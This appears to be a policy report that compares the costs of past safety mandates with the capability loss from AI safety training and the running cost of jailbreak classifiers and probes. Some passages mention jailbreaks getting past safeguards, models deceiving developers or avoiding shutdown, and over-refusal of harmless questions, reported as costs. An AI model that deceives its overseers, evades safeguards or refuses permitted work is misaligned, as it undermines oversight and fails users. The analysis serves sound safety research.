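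Taxpayers would have covered much of the cost of carbon capture. A federal tax credit pays $85 for each ton of carbon dioxide stored underground, and a coal plant emits roughly a ton per megawatt-hour, so the credit could be worth more than the $60 per megawatt-hour that capture adds. The Biden administration relied on the credit when it judged the cost reasonable. Customers could therefore have paid only a small share of the cost, even though the cost to society was very large.

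On September 14, 2026, EPA repealed most of the 2024 rule, including all the requirements based on 90 percent capture. EPA estimates savings of up to $310 billion, more than 800 times what it expects from repealing the rest. It argues that the technology is not available at the scale and pace the rule required, and that the costs were unreasonable and would have closed many plants early. Chemnick (2026) reported in *Power plant repeal*, citing utility industry sources, that a draft had made a similar case.

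The technical objection has some merit. Only two large coal plants in North America had captured carbon dioxide commercially, and one of them, in Texas, switched its equipment off for three years when oil prices fell. But EPA reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 from much the same evidence. Its case against the remaining limits is mainly legal. It now argues that Congress never gave it authority to regulate power plants because of climate change, an argument that would apply even if capture were free. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) predicted immediate lawsuits over the repeal.

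### Table saws

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated that doctors and hospitals treated about 49,000 table saw blade injuries in 2017, of which 9 percent were amputations. SawStop makes table saws that detect skin touching the blade and stop the blade within milliseconds. The technology's inventor asked CPSC in 2003 to require this level of safety on every table saw.

CPSC first proposed a rule for table saws in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The rule would require that a saw cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe approaching the blade at one metre per second. According to the revised proposal, published in the Federal Register (2023), the price of the cheapest saws would "more than double to $400 or more." These saws sold for as little as $139, so the increase would be at least $261, which is 188 percent of the old price and 65 percent of the new one.

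Small portable table saws, known as bench saws, make up 79 percent of sales, and CPSC expected their prices to rise by $285 to $700. Even on the most expensive bench saw, which sold for $1,399, the increase would have made up 17 to 33 percent of the new price. CPSC expected total table saw sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent.

These forecasts deserve the same suspicion as the carmakers' forecasts about exhaust rules. The high cost estimate for bench saws came from the Power Tool Institute, whose members would have had to redesign their products, and the low one came from SawStop, which stood to gain from the rule. In 2012 SawStop put the extra materials and labour at about $58 per saw, and CPSC expected costs to fall after about five years. But $58 would be nearly 30 percent of the price of the cheapest saw, so even the low estimate implied a substantial added cost for the cheapest models.

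CPSC calculated that the benefits would exceed the costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. This is slightly too high, because CPSC assumed that the device would prevent 90 percent of the harm from blade injuries but used 100 percent in its final calculation. Correcting this gives $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. The return is still high, and most of it would go to the people who buy the saws, though many of them had told CPSC that they would rather accept the risk than pay for the device.

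CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023) record a 3–1 vote for the revised proposal. The dissenter, Peter Feldman, objected mainly because SawStop held more than 100 patents, and he feared that the rule would give it a monopoly. Seven months after the vote, SawStop sued Felder, which CPSC staff had named as a potential competitor. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) cites the suit as evidence that SawStop meant to use its patents to act as a gatekeeper. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, warned that most or all small table saw manufacturers would leave the market.

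In 2025, President Trump removed the three commissioners who had voted for the rule. A court ordered them reinstated in June, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold in July. The two remaining commissioners, Feldman and Douglas Dziak, withdrew the proposal in August.

CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) objects to unnecessary costs, restricted choice and reduced competition. It covers six proposals, two of which concerned the agency's own disclosure procedures and would not have raised product prices. The withdrawal became official on September 29 with a notice in the Federal Register (2025), and CPSC would have to issue a new proposal to revive any of the rules.

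### California's electric car quota

In 1990 California's air regulator ordered large carmakers to make 2 percent of the cars they offered in the state emission-free by 1998, 5 percent by 2001 and 10 percent by 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. Estimates of how much more one would cost than a gasoline car ranged from a few thousand dollars to about $20,000. If a battery car cost $15,000 more than a $20,000 gasoline car, the extra cost would be 43 percent of its $35,000 price.

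But a carmaker could spread that cost over all its customers. At $15,000 per electric car, a 2 percent quota comes to $300 per car sold, or 1.5 percent of the price, and a 10 percent quota comes to $1,500, or 7 percent. A quota can therefore force firms to develop a very expensive technology at a moderate total cost. This works for exhaust because replacing a tenth of the cars removes roughly a tenth of the pollution. It would work less well for AI if a single unsafe system could do enormous damage.

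Early electric cars were also much less capable than gasoline cars. General Motors' EV1, with its original batteries, could travel less than 100 miles on a charge and took hours to recharge. Battery experts told California's regulator in 1995 that better batteries would not be ready by 1998, and in 1996 the regulator dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. Carmakers later sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate fuel economy, and in 2003 California let them meet most of the quota with hybrids and very clean gasoline cars.

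California adopted a much stricter successor in 2022. It required 35 percent of 2026 models to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid cars, rising to 100 percent in 2035. Batteries had become about 90 percent cheaper since 2010, and the state expected buyers to save money over the life of the car. The remaining problem was demand, because electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up only about a quarter of California's new-car sales in 2024. Carmakers argued that they could not reach the targets.

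In 2025, after lobbying by Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers, Congress took away California's authority to enforce the 2035 phase-out, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. Congress used a law that lets the Senate cancel recent federal regulations by a simple majority. California and ten other states sued on the day President Trump signed the measure, arguing that California's permission to set its own standards was never a regulation under that law.

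The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *California v. United States* lists no ruling on that argument. In July 2026 an appeals court decided only that some trade groups may join the case. In September a judge in a separate case temporarily stopped EPA from sending Congress four older California permissions, one of them from 2009. As of December 2026, the 2035 phase-out therefore remains blocked, while the older standards have some temporary protection.

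### The seat-belt interlock

Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s. A 1972 regulation would have required air bags or automatic belts by 1975, according to the Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001). It let carmakers fit an interlock in the meantime, and most did. From August 1973, a new car with an interlock would start only if the driver was seated with the belt fastened or pulled out at least four inches, according to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004). Regulators hoped this would stop people from leaving the belt buckled behind the seat or tying a knot in it, as they had usually done to silence earlier warning buzzers.

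The interlock needed only some switches and a simple circuit. Even at $50 it would have been about 1 percent of the price of an average 1975 car, but drivers hated it. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that carmakers had only about six months to install the system, that its faults bothered even people who buckled up, and that many Americans saw it as government overreach. In October 1974 Congress prohibited regulators from requiring interlocks and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. Congress has since lifted the buzzer limit, but regulators still cannot require an interlock.

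The interlock's main burden was a small annoyance on every trip, and voters reacted to that far more strongly than they ever did to the hundreds of dollars that other safety equipment adds to the price of a car. A teardown cost estimate would not have predicted this reaction. An AI safeguard that used little computing could fail in the same way if it interrupted people many times a day.

### How the air bag rule survived

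In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found that air bags were technically and economically feasible but declined to require them because, after the anger over the interlock, he expected the public to resist. His successor, Brock Adams, reversed the decision in 1977. He required either air bags or automatic belts in new cars, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year and covering all cars by 1984.

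The Reagan administration rescinded the rule in October 1981. Regulators had expected carmakers to put air bags in 60 percent of cars, but carmakers now planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, so regulators doubted that they would save many lives and considered the cost of about $1 billion unjustified. That cost was about $110 a car over one year's sales of about 9 million cars, or a little over 1 percent of the average price in 1981. Air bags would have cost more, perhaps 5 percent of the price in the first small production runs.

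Insurance companies challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should have considered requiring air bags alone, and that it had given no reason for not doing so. Five of them also thought the agency had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. The Court sent the matter back for a better explanation but did not order the government to require air bags.

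In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule phasing in automatic protection between the 1987 and 1990 models. The rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. Many states passed laws, but too few met the conditions, so the rule stayed. In 1991 Congress made air bags themselves compulsory in all cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. By then carmakers were already fitting them widely, and their cost was falling towards the small share of a car's price that it is today.

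A list of failed mandates drawn up in 1982 would have included the air bag mandate, which later returned. Some of the rules that governments withdrew in 2025 and 2026 may also return, so whether a mandate counts as a failure depends partly on when the list is made.

How a rule ends also depends on its legal form. EPA has to defend its repeal of the 2024 carbon rule in court because *State Farm* requires a reasoned explanation for rescinding a final rule. CPSC could withdraw its table-saw rule more easily because it was only a proposal. Congress did not have to give a reasoned explanation when it banned the interlock.

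### Did cost decide?

The table compares the projected price shares and gives the compute multiplier (*k*) that would produce the same share for an AI system if computing makes up half its price. The electric car figures assume the $15,000 difference used above.

| Mandate | Projected price share | Equivalent *k* | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | About 1% | 1.02 | Congress banned the requirement in 1974 |
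| Air bags or automatic belts, 1977 rule | 1–5% | 1.02–1.1 | Rescinded in 1981, later replaced; air bags compulsory by statute |
| California's 1990 quota, spread over all cars | 1.5–7% | 1.03–1.15 | Weakened in 1996 and 2003; 2035 successor blocked |
| The same quota, per electric car | 43% | 2.5 | As above |
| Carbon capture, 2015 rule | 17–19% | 1.4–1.5 | In force; EPA proposes repeal |
| Carbon capture, 2024 rule | 43% before tax credit | 2.5 | Repealed in September 2026 |
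| Table saws, cheapest model | 65% | 4.8 | Withdrawn in 2025 |

The cost shares for mandates that were weakened, delayed or withdrawn are mostly higher than those for mandates that lasted. Among the mandates that lasted, car pollution controls, scrubbers and double hulls all had shares between about 7 and 15 percent. Nuclear power is the exception, at about 35 percent, and its rules outlasted the demand for new reactors.

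Part of the gap comes from comparing forecasts with results. The figures for surviving mandates mostly describe equipment that firms built, often after years of making it cheaper. The figures for table saws and carbon capture are projections, and nobody will find out how far those costs would have fallen. If the government had abandoned air bags for good in 1981, their price share in this comparison would be 5 percent instead of the 1.4 percent they reached. Correcting for later cost reductions would narrow the gap, but a fall as large as the air bag's would still leave the cheapest table saw with a price share of about 34 percent.

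One way to judge how much cost mattered is to imagine that compliance had been free. The interlock mandate failed even though the device cost almost nothing. Free capture equipment would have removed most of the utilities' reasons to fight the 2024 rule, though they would still have had to pay for the energy it uses. For California's first quota, cost and unready technology were almost the same problem, because no carmaker could buy a battery that matched the range of a gasoline tank at an ordinary price. The state's 2035 phase-out failed after batteries had become much cheaper, which suggests that politics and weak demand were the main causes.

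Politics explains much of the timing. The same administration withdrew the table-saw rule, repealed the carbon rule and signed the measure against California between June 2025 and September 2026. If the 2024 election had gone the other way, all three rules might well be in force or close to it.

The table-saw rule, however, was still only a proposal 22 years after SawStop's petition, under administrations of both parties, so an election can't explain the delay. Cost probably contributed, along with the patents. Firms have a strong reason to oppose an expensive rule, and the longer they can delay it, the more likely it is that a government hostile to the rule will take office. Much of the effect of a rule's cost may therefore come from exposing the rule to other risks, such as a change of government.

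### How high the ceiling might be

Three mandates in the table cost more than 40 percent of the price of the product itself, and governments weakened or withdrew all three. This is weak evidence of a ceiling on how expensive a mandate can be and still survive. Even if each rule had a 63 percent chance of surviving, all three would fail about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The cases are also not independent, because two of them ended under the same administration. With so few cases, the evidence is consistent with a ceiling of 40 percent, a ceiling of 70 percent or no fixed ceiling.

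Adding more failed rules would help only a little, because many expensive mandates are never proposed. CPSC, for example, can adopt a rule only if it finds that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, so its staff have little reason to draft rules that would obviously fail that test. When agencies do propose rules that cost a large share of a product's price, the benefits tend to be unusually large, as they were for the table-saw rule. A rule with the same cost but less convincing benefits would probably do worse. This matters for AI because people disagree strongly about how much harm a safety mandate would prevent.

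Governments sometimes ban a product outright. The United States banned ozone-depleting propellants in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and manufacturers switched to other propellants at little cost. Buyers hardly noticed because the replacements worked about as well. If a safer AI system needed a hundred times the computing, mandating it would in effect ban advanced AI for most uses, and customers would have to use weaker models or human labour instead. Whether voters and companies would accept that depends on how much worse those alternatives are, and none of the rules in the table comes close to testing this.

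## Experiments on how much capability safety training removes

AI researchers test a language model before and after safety training, much as engineers price car safety rules with before-and-after comparisons. The drop in score is a capability penalty, which many papers call the alignment tax. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, results ranged from a small gain to a loss of about half the model's score. Crude training caused the largest losses. Newer methods keep the average score nearly level but often cause a sizeable loss on at least one test.

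### The before-and-after test

The tax is a model's average score on a set of tests before safety training minus its average score after, usually in percentage points. Researchers typically fine-tune an open model (train it a little further) on harmful requests paired with refusals or on pairs of better and worse answers. They measure safety by counting harmful answers, and capability by counting correct answers in mathematics, science or coding.

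The first results were fairly encouraging. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that giving language models examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant did not compromise the performance of the large models. In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers reported that training on human feedback lowered scores on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation, but that mixing some of the original training text back in reversed much of the drop.

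Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, have reopened the question of how much capability safety training removes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these models are often at least as vulnerable as ordinary ones. Safety training therefore has more to fix in them, and their reasoning is easier to damage than the skills of ordinary models.

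### Large losses in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests in two ways. The SafeChain dataset contains long reasoning before each answer, while the DirectRefusal dataset contains the same short thought every time, followed by a refusal. The table gives scores in percent.

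| Version of the model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The model probably learned to think briefly about everything, though the experiment didn't test this. The training took ten minutes on eight chips, so it cost almost nothing, and nearly all of the downside was lost ability. SafeChain lowered scores by 7 points on average and removed only half of the harmful answers. Some of these differences are noisy because AIME has just 30 problems, so a ten-point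 drop means three more wrong answers.

Results for two other models suggest that much of the loss came from poor training methods. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain training, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers and they resembled its own. A model called LIMO lost 8 points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before (30.5 percent, up from 29.5).

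### Uneven losses from the same training

Refusal data are a crude way to train a model for safety. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a broader dataset of preferred and rejected answers, meant to teach helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It trained an added layer whose influence could be adjusted from 0 (off) through 1 (as trained) to 2 (double strength).

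At strength 1, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 71.4 to 70.4 percent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 82.2 to 72.7. At double strength the scores were 69.3 and 65.5. Testing only knowledge would have suggested a negligible loss of capability and missed the serious loss in maths. The same data raised the GSM8K score of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 57.0 to 60.7, although at double strength it fell to 54.7. Whether capability falls or rises, and by how much, therefore depends on the model and the strength as well as on the training data.

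Zhu and colleagues traced one loss to preference data that contained only single questions. At double strength, the model's score on follow-up questions dropped from 7.0 to 5.6 out of 10. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about parked cars and was then supposed to list their colours from last to first, but it ranked colours by popularity instead of using the puzzle's answer. When the researchers first gave a model more training on long conversations, the score dropped only from 7.2 to 7.1. A developer could fix this sort of loss by collecting better data.

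### Gains and small losses

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, found that safety training increased capability. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests and trained it to draft an answer, criticise the draft and revise it. A judge model graded the answers on up to 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On one set of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 91 to 34 percent, while accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K rose by about 4 percent.

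This is weak evidence that safety training generally makes models more capable. Standard preference training, with eight times as many steps, raised the maths score almost as much, so the 167 questions can't explain the gain. Removing the original safety training may also have damaged the model's maths ability, in which case later training of either kind may just have repaired it.

The gain also required more computing. Dineen and colleagues' formula gives 13,360 calls to the judge per training step (167 questions about each of 5 attempts at 16 requests), or 1.3 million over the whole run. The finished model also writes a draft and a critique before its final answer, which could more than double the computing per answer. Leike's inference-based measure could then give a tax above 100 percent, even though the model's score went up.

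Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for some models about 1 percent of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then described situations to the models and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The extra documents cut the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent on topics the documents didn't cover.

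The average score on seven capability tests, after further standard training, was 45 to 47 percent with the documents and 49 percent without. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, which is fair for the average but understates the loss on some tests. The model trained with the documents throughout scored 55 percent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, compared with 66 percent for the model without them. Guessing would score 50 percent. Some of that gap may be chance, because the researchers could not repeat the runs, which took about 20,000 chip-hours per model. Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of training gave nearly the same safety benefit and an average score of 47 percent.

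### Methods meant to remove the loss

Each step of safety training changes a model's parameters in the direction that most improves its answers to the safety data. The same change can disturb whatever the model needs for other tasks. One remedy is to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, an approach described in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use a subtler method called orthogonal gradient projection. From a few hundred examples of general tasks, they estimate which directions of change affect those tasks, and they subtract that part from every safety step. If *g* is the safety step and *u* is a direction of length 1 that they want to protect, the new step is

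*g* − (*g* · *u*)*u*.

IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 64.3 to 51.9 percent. With projection, the score was 64.0 percent, and the model resisted harmful requests about as well as it did after ordinary safety training. On Llama 3.1 8B, projection recovered only 60 percent of the loss. Projection also lengthened the first stage of Qwen's safety training by about 60 percent, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

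Qwen's MMLU score fell more with projection than without it. The score was 73.5 percent before safety training, 72.1 after ordinary safety training and 70.6 after projected training. The headline result, an average gain that rises from 34 to 43 percent, is also less impressive than it looks. It averages the relative changes on ten tests of safety and capability, and about 85 percent of the improvement comes from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions on which the model's score rose from 0.5 to 3.0 percent. The researchers themselves tell readers to rely on the individual tests.

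*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the conflicting part of a safety training step only when the step would harm reasoning, and trains the model on reasoning problems at the same time. The paper describes the tax as effectively eliminated. The average capability score rose from 45.9 to 47.4 percent in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 in one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 in one with 14 billion. For the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, the paper reports a fall in MMLU from 86.6 to 85.3. These changes are small, but the original models did not get the extra reasoning practice. They might have improved with it, and the measured tax would then be larger.

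The 7-billion-parameter model's score on a coding test also fell, from 39.8 to 33.7 percent. A bigger problem is that it refused more harmless questions. The refusal rate on questions that only look dangerous rose from 5 percent in the original model to 48 percent in the version used for the main results. Training on harmless examples lowered the rate to 22 percent but made the model slightly less safe. A model that refuses a harmless question is no help to the user on that question, and maths and coding scores don't measure this loss.

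### A geometric definition

All of these experiments define the tax by the tests the researchers chose. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a definition based on how a model stores information. Researchers could in principle use this definition to predict the loss before any safety training.

At each layer, a model represents what it is processing as a list of *d* numbers, which can be pictured as a point in *d*-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, *v*. This has some support, since earlier researchers found that refusal depends largely on a single direction. Each skill also has a direction, *c*, along which performance improves fastest. Alignment training moves the point, and the developer limits the length of the move to *B* so that the model stays close to the original. Safety improves by the part of the move along *v*,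 and the skill changes by the part along *c*.

The result depends on the angle α between *v* and *c*. At 90 degrees, training can move the full distance *B* along *v* without affecting the skill. At 120 degrees, the same move lowers the skill by half of *B*, because cos 120° = −0.5. If training instead moves the same distance at right angles to *c*, the skill is unchanged and the safety gain is *B* sin 120°, or 0.87*B*. Giving up 13 percent of the safety gain therefore avoids any loss of skill. Orthogonal gradient projection applies the same idea to a model's parameters.

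For a single skill, Young defines the tax rate as

τ = cos² α.

For several skills, τ is the squared length of the shadow that *v* casts on the space their directions span. The most safety a developer can gain without changing any skill is

*B* √(1 − τ).

The safety that can be gained without losing capability is 87 percent of the maximum at τ = 0.25 and 32 percent at τ = 0.9. The tax is zero when τ is zero. Even a fairly high rate leaves a lot of safety that doesn't reduce capability, as long as the training method can find it.

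Squaring the cosine, however, discards its sign. The rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but at 60 degrees a move towards safety improves the skill, which is a negative tax. Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but for a single skill this is true only if the two directions are opposite. If they coincide, safety and skill rise together. A high τ therefore means that a developer can't change one without changing the other, for better or worse.

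The theory also predicts that only part of τ can shrink as models grow. That part comes from crowding, because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions and some overlap by accident. With *m* unrelated skills and *d* dimensions, it is about *m*/*d*, so for 100 skills it would be 2.5 percent at 4,000 dimensions and 0.6 percent at 16,000. It shrinks only if the number of skills grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. The rest of τ comes from real overlap. Writing persuasively and writing manipulatively, for instance, both require understanding what the reader believes, so a bigger model may not separate them.

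Young suggests measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes, but ran no experiments. The projection study includes a rough version of this for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After preference training, the drop in IFEval score shrank with size, from 6.5 points to 2.2 and then 1.1. After training on example answers, the drops were 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, with no such trend. Three small models are too few to establish whether the tax shrinks with size. Young's theory holds only for small changes to a model and for average inputs, and Young expects the tax to be higher when safety must withstand deliberate attacks.

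### From lost points to a compute multiplier

A loss of 12 points on IFEval can't be compared directly with the price of an air bag. One way to convert it is to estimate how much more computing would win the points back. This requires knowing how scores rise with computing, and most of these papers give only a single model's score before and after safety training. The projection study, however, tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 in the same way before any extra safety training. IFEval scores were 22.6, 54.7 and 64.3 percent, and MMLU scores were 37.1, 65.4 and 73.5 percent.

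Ordinary safety training lowered the 7-billion model's IFEval score to 51.9 percent, below that of the untouched 3-billion model. By interpolation on a logarithmic scale, an untouched model with about 2.6 billion parameters would get the same score. The safety training therefore reduced instruction-following as much as shrinking the model by a factor of 7 / 2.6, or 2.7, would have. The computing a model needs per token rises roughly in proportion to its size, so 2.7 can serve as the compute multiplier *k*. The table shows *k* for the other scores, calculated the same way, and converts it to a price share, assuming as before that computing makes up half the price.

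| Test | Safety training | Score before | Score after | *k* | Price share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Ordinary | 64.3 | 51.9 | 2.7 | 46% |
| IFEval | With projection | 64.3 | 64.0 | 1.03 | 2% |
| MMLU | Ordinary | 73.5 | 72.1 | 1.15 | 7% |
| MMLU | With projection | 73.5 | 70.6 | 1.35 | 15% |

By this conversion, projection nearly eliminates the tax on following instructions but doubles the tax on knowledge. For one model and one set of safety data, the price shares range from far below the 10 percent threshold for a substantial tax to almost 50 percent. The relevant figure depends on what a customer uses the model for.

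The conversion is rough. It is based on the smaller model without safety training that matches the safety-trained one, and it assumes that the same ratio would apply if a developer enlarged the safe model to catch up. If scores kept rising above 7 billion parameters as they did between 3 and 7 billion, catching up on IFEval would take 3.0 times the computing. If they levelled off, it would take more. But nobody would buy that much computing to fix a problem that another hour of training mostly solves. The relevant tax is the cost of the cheapest remedy, so 46 percent is better read as the penalty for using a bad method.

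More computing at inference could also recover lost points, but the amount needed depends on the starting score. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, unrelated to safety, making a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model think longer raised its MATH-500 score from 71 to 86 percent and used 4.8 times as many tokens. Going from 86 to 89 percent multiplied the token count by another 1.7, so each doubling added about half as many points as before. Recovering a 3-point loss therefore takes more computing near the top of a test's scale than in the middle.

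The results of Huang and colleagues don't support even a rough conversion, because they include no scores for smaller models or for different amounts of thinking. If short refusals taught the model not to think at length, letting it think longer might not help. The results show only that DirectRefusal removed 137 percent of what reasoning training had added.

The choice of test can determine whether safety training appears to add or remove capability. In the InstructGPT paper, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Measured by preference, *k* was below 0.01, but it was above 1 on the reading and translation tests where scores fell.

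### Refusal as a stand-in for alignment

Except for the work on pretraining, these experiments mostly measure safety by whether a model refuses or avoids harmful content. A model can refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still deceive its developers when that helps it finish a task. Tice and colleagues come closer to testing for this, but a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about avoiding shutdown is weak evidence of what a capable system would do when it has the opportunity. Training a model to refuse could remove much less capability than aligning it would, or the two losses could be unrelated.

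Most of the models have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and even DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025. The tests are short questions with known answers, whereas current models carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Small losses can compound over tasks that long. For example, if safety training lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99.5 to 99 percent, the difference would barely show on a short test, but the chance of completing a 100-step task that any error would ruin would fall from 61 to 37 percent.

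In every one of these experiments, the researchers or a grading model could also recognise a safe answer. Developers of a system more capable than its overseers wouldn't have that advantage. They might have to limit what it may do, check its work with slower methods or build it on different principles. These before-and-after scores give no indication of what those measures would cost.

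## What safeguards cost to run in deployed models

Developers already run some safety checks on public models and can measure the cost. In 2025, Anthropic's screen for dangerous requests added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to answer users, which is roughly 6 to 11 percent of the price. A 2026 version adds about 1 percent, or at most half a percent of the price. Safeguards also burden users when they refuse harmless requests or pass them to a weaker model. This burden has been small for most people but very large for some, especially biologists.

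### The first constitutional classifiers

Safety training stops many harmful answers, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past it. A constitutional classifier is a second defence, a separate and usually smaller model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content and blocks what it flags. The "constitution" is a written list of what to allow and block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes many sample requests and answers based on the list, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them.

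Anthropic tested 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts on a Claude model. Classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 people, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. Anthropic reduced the computing partly by building the classifiers from a smaller model. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), estimates from a random sample of real queries that the classifiers still add 23.7 percent to the computing required.

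Screening adds only to the computing used to answer users. If that computing makes up a quarter of the price (*c*, computing's share of the price, = 0.25), screening's share of the price is 5.6 percent. Counting all computing (*c* = 0.5) raises it to 10.6 percent, just above the threshold for a substantial tax. The lower figure is probably closer to the true share, although the 0.25 is a guess.

The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, few enough that the increase could be due to chance. Even if a refused conversation is worth nothing to the user, this adds only about 0.4 percent to the price share.

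### Reusing the model's own computations

Running a second model repeats much of the work the main model has already done to process the same text. The main model represents the text as numbers called activations, which contain information about what the text means. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of using these activations. One, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a danger score. The other retrains a copy of the main model's final layer as a classifier and shares all the earlier layers with the main model.

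| Method | Extra computing | Price share, *c* = 0.25 | Price share, *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large separate classifier | 25% | 5.9% | 11% |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Small separate classifier | 2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

The retrained layer detected dangerous requests slightly better than the large classifier, and the probe did about as well as the small one. The cost figures for the two new methods are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' designs confidential.

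Evidence from Google's models supports the low figure for probes. A probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports probes that outperform a language model used as a classifier and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing the 8 percent of cases where the probe was least certain to a language model reduced errors further, though the error bars are wide.

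The main doubt in 2025 was whether probes would withstand deliberate attack. The attackers in Anthropic's data had been trying to beat other classifiers, so the results didn't show how well a probe would work against people trying to beat it.

### Cheap checks first

The first constitutional classifiers judged requests and answers separately, so they could miss a danger that was clear only from the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with one classifier that reads each answer alongside its request. The new classifier was harder to fool but needed 50 percent more computation than the old pair.

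They then reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and an expensive one examines only what looks suspicious. If the cheap check costs *C*₁, the expensive one costs *C*₂ and a fraction *f* of traffic needs both, the average cost is

*C* = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂.

In the first cascade, the first check was a classifier that cost a third as much as the second, and about 10 percent of traffic went on to the second check. The total was 0.33 + 0.10, or 43 percent of *C*₂, the cost of running the second check on all traffic. In the final system, a linear probe does the first check at almost no cost and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, which cuts the total to 5.5 percent of *C*₂, another eightfold reduction. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check because flagged exchanges get a closer look instead of a refusal.

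The table compares the four systems. The price shares assume that the old system in this comparison still added 23.7 percent to the computing.

| System | Extra computing | Price share, *c* = 0.25 | Price share, *c* = 0.5 | Real traffic refused | Serious flaws per million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 23.7% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 36% | 8.2% | 15% | 0.038% | 9 |
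| Cascade of two classifiers | 6.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.036% | 9 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.050% | 5 |

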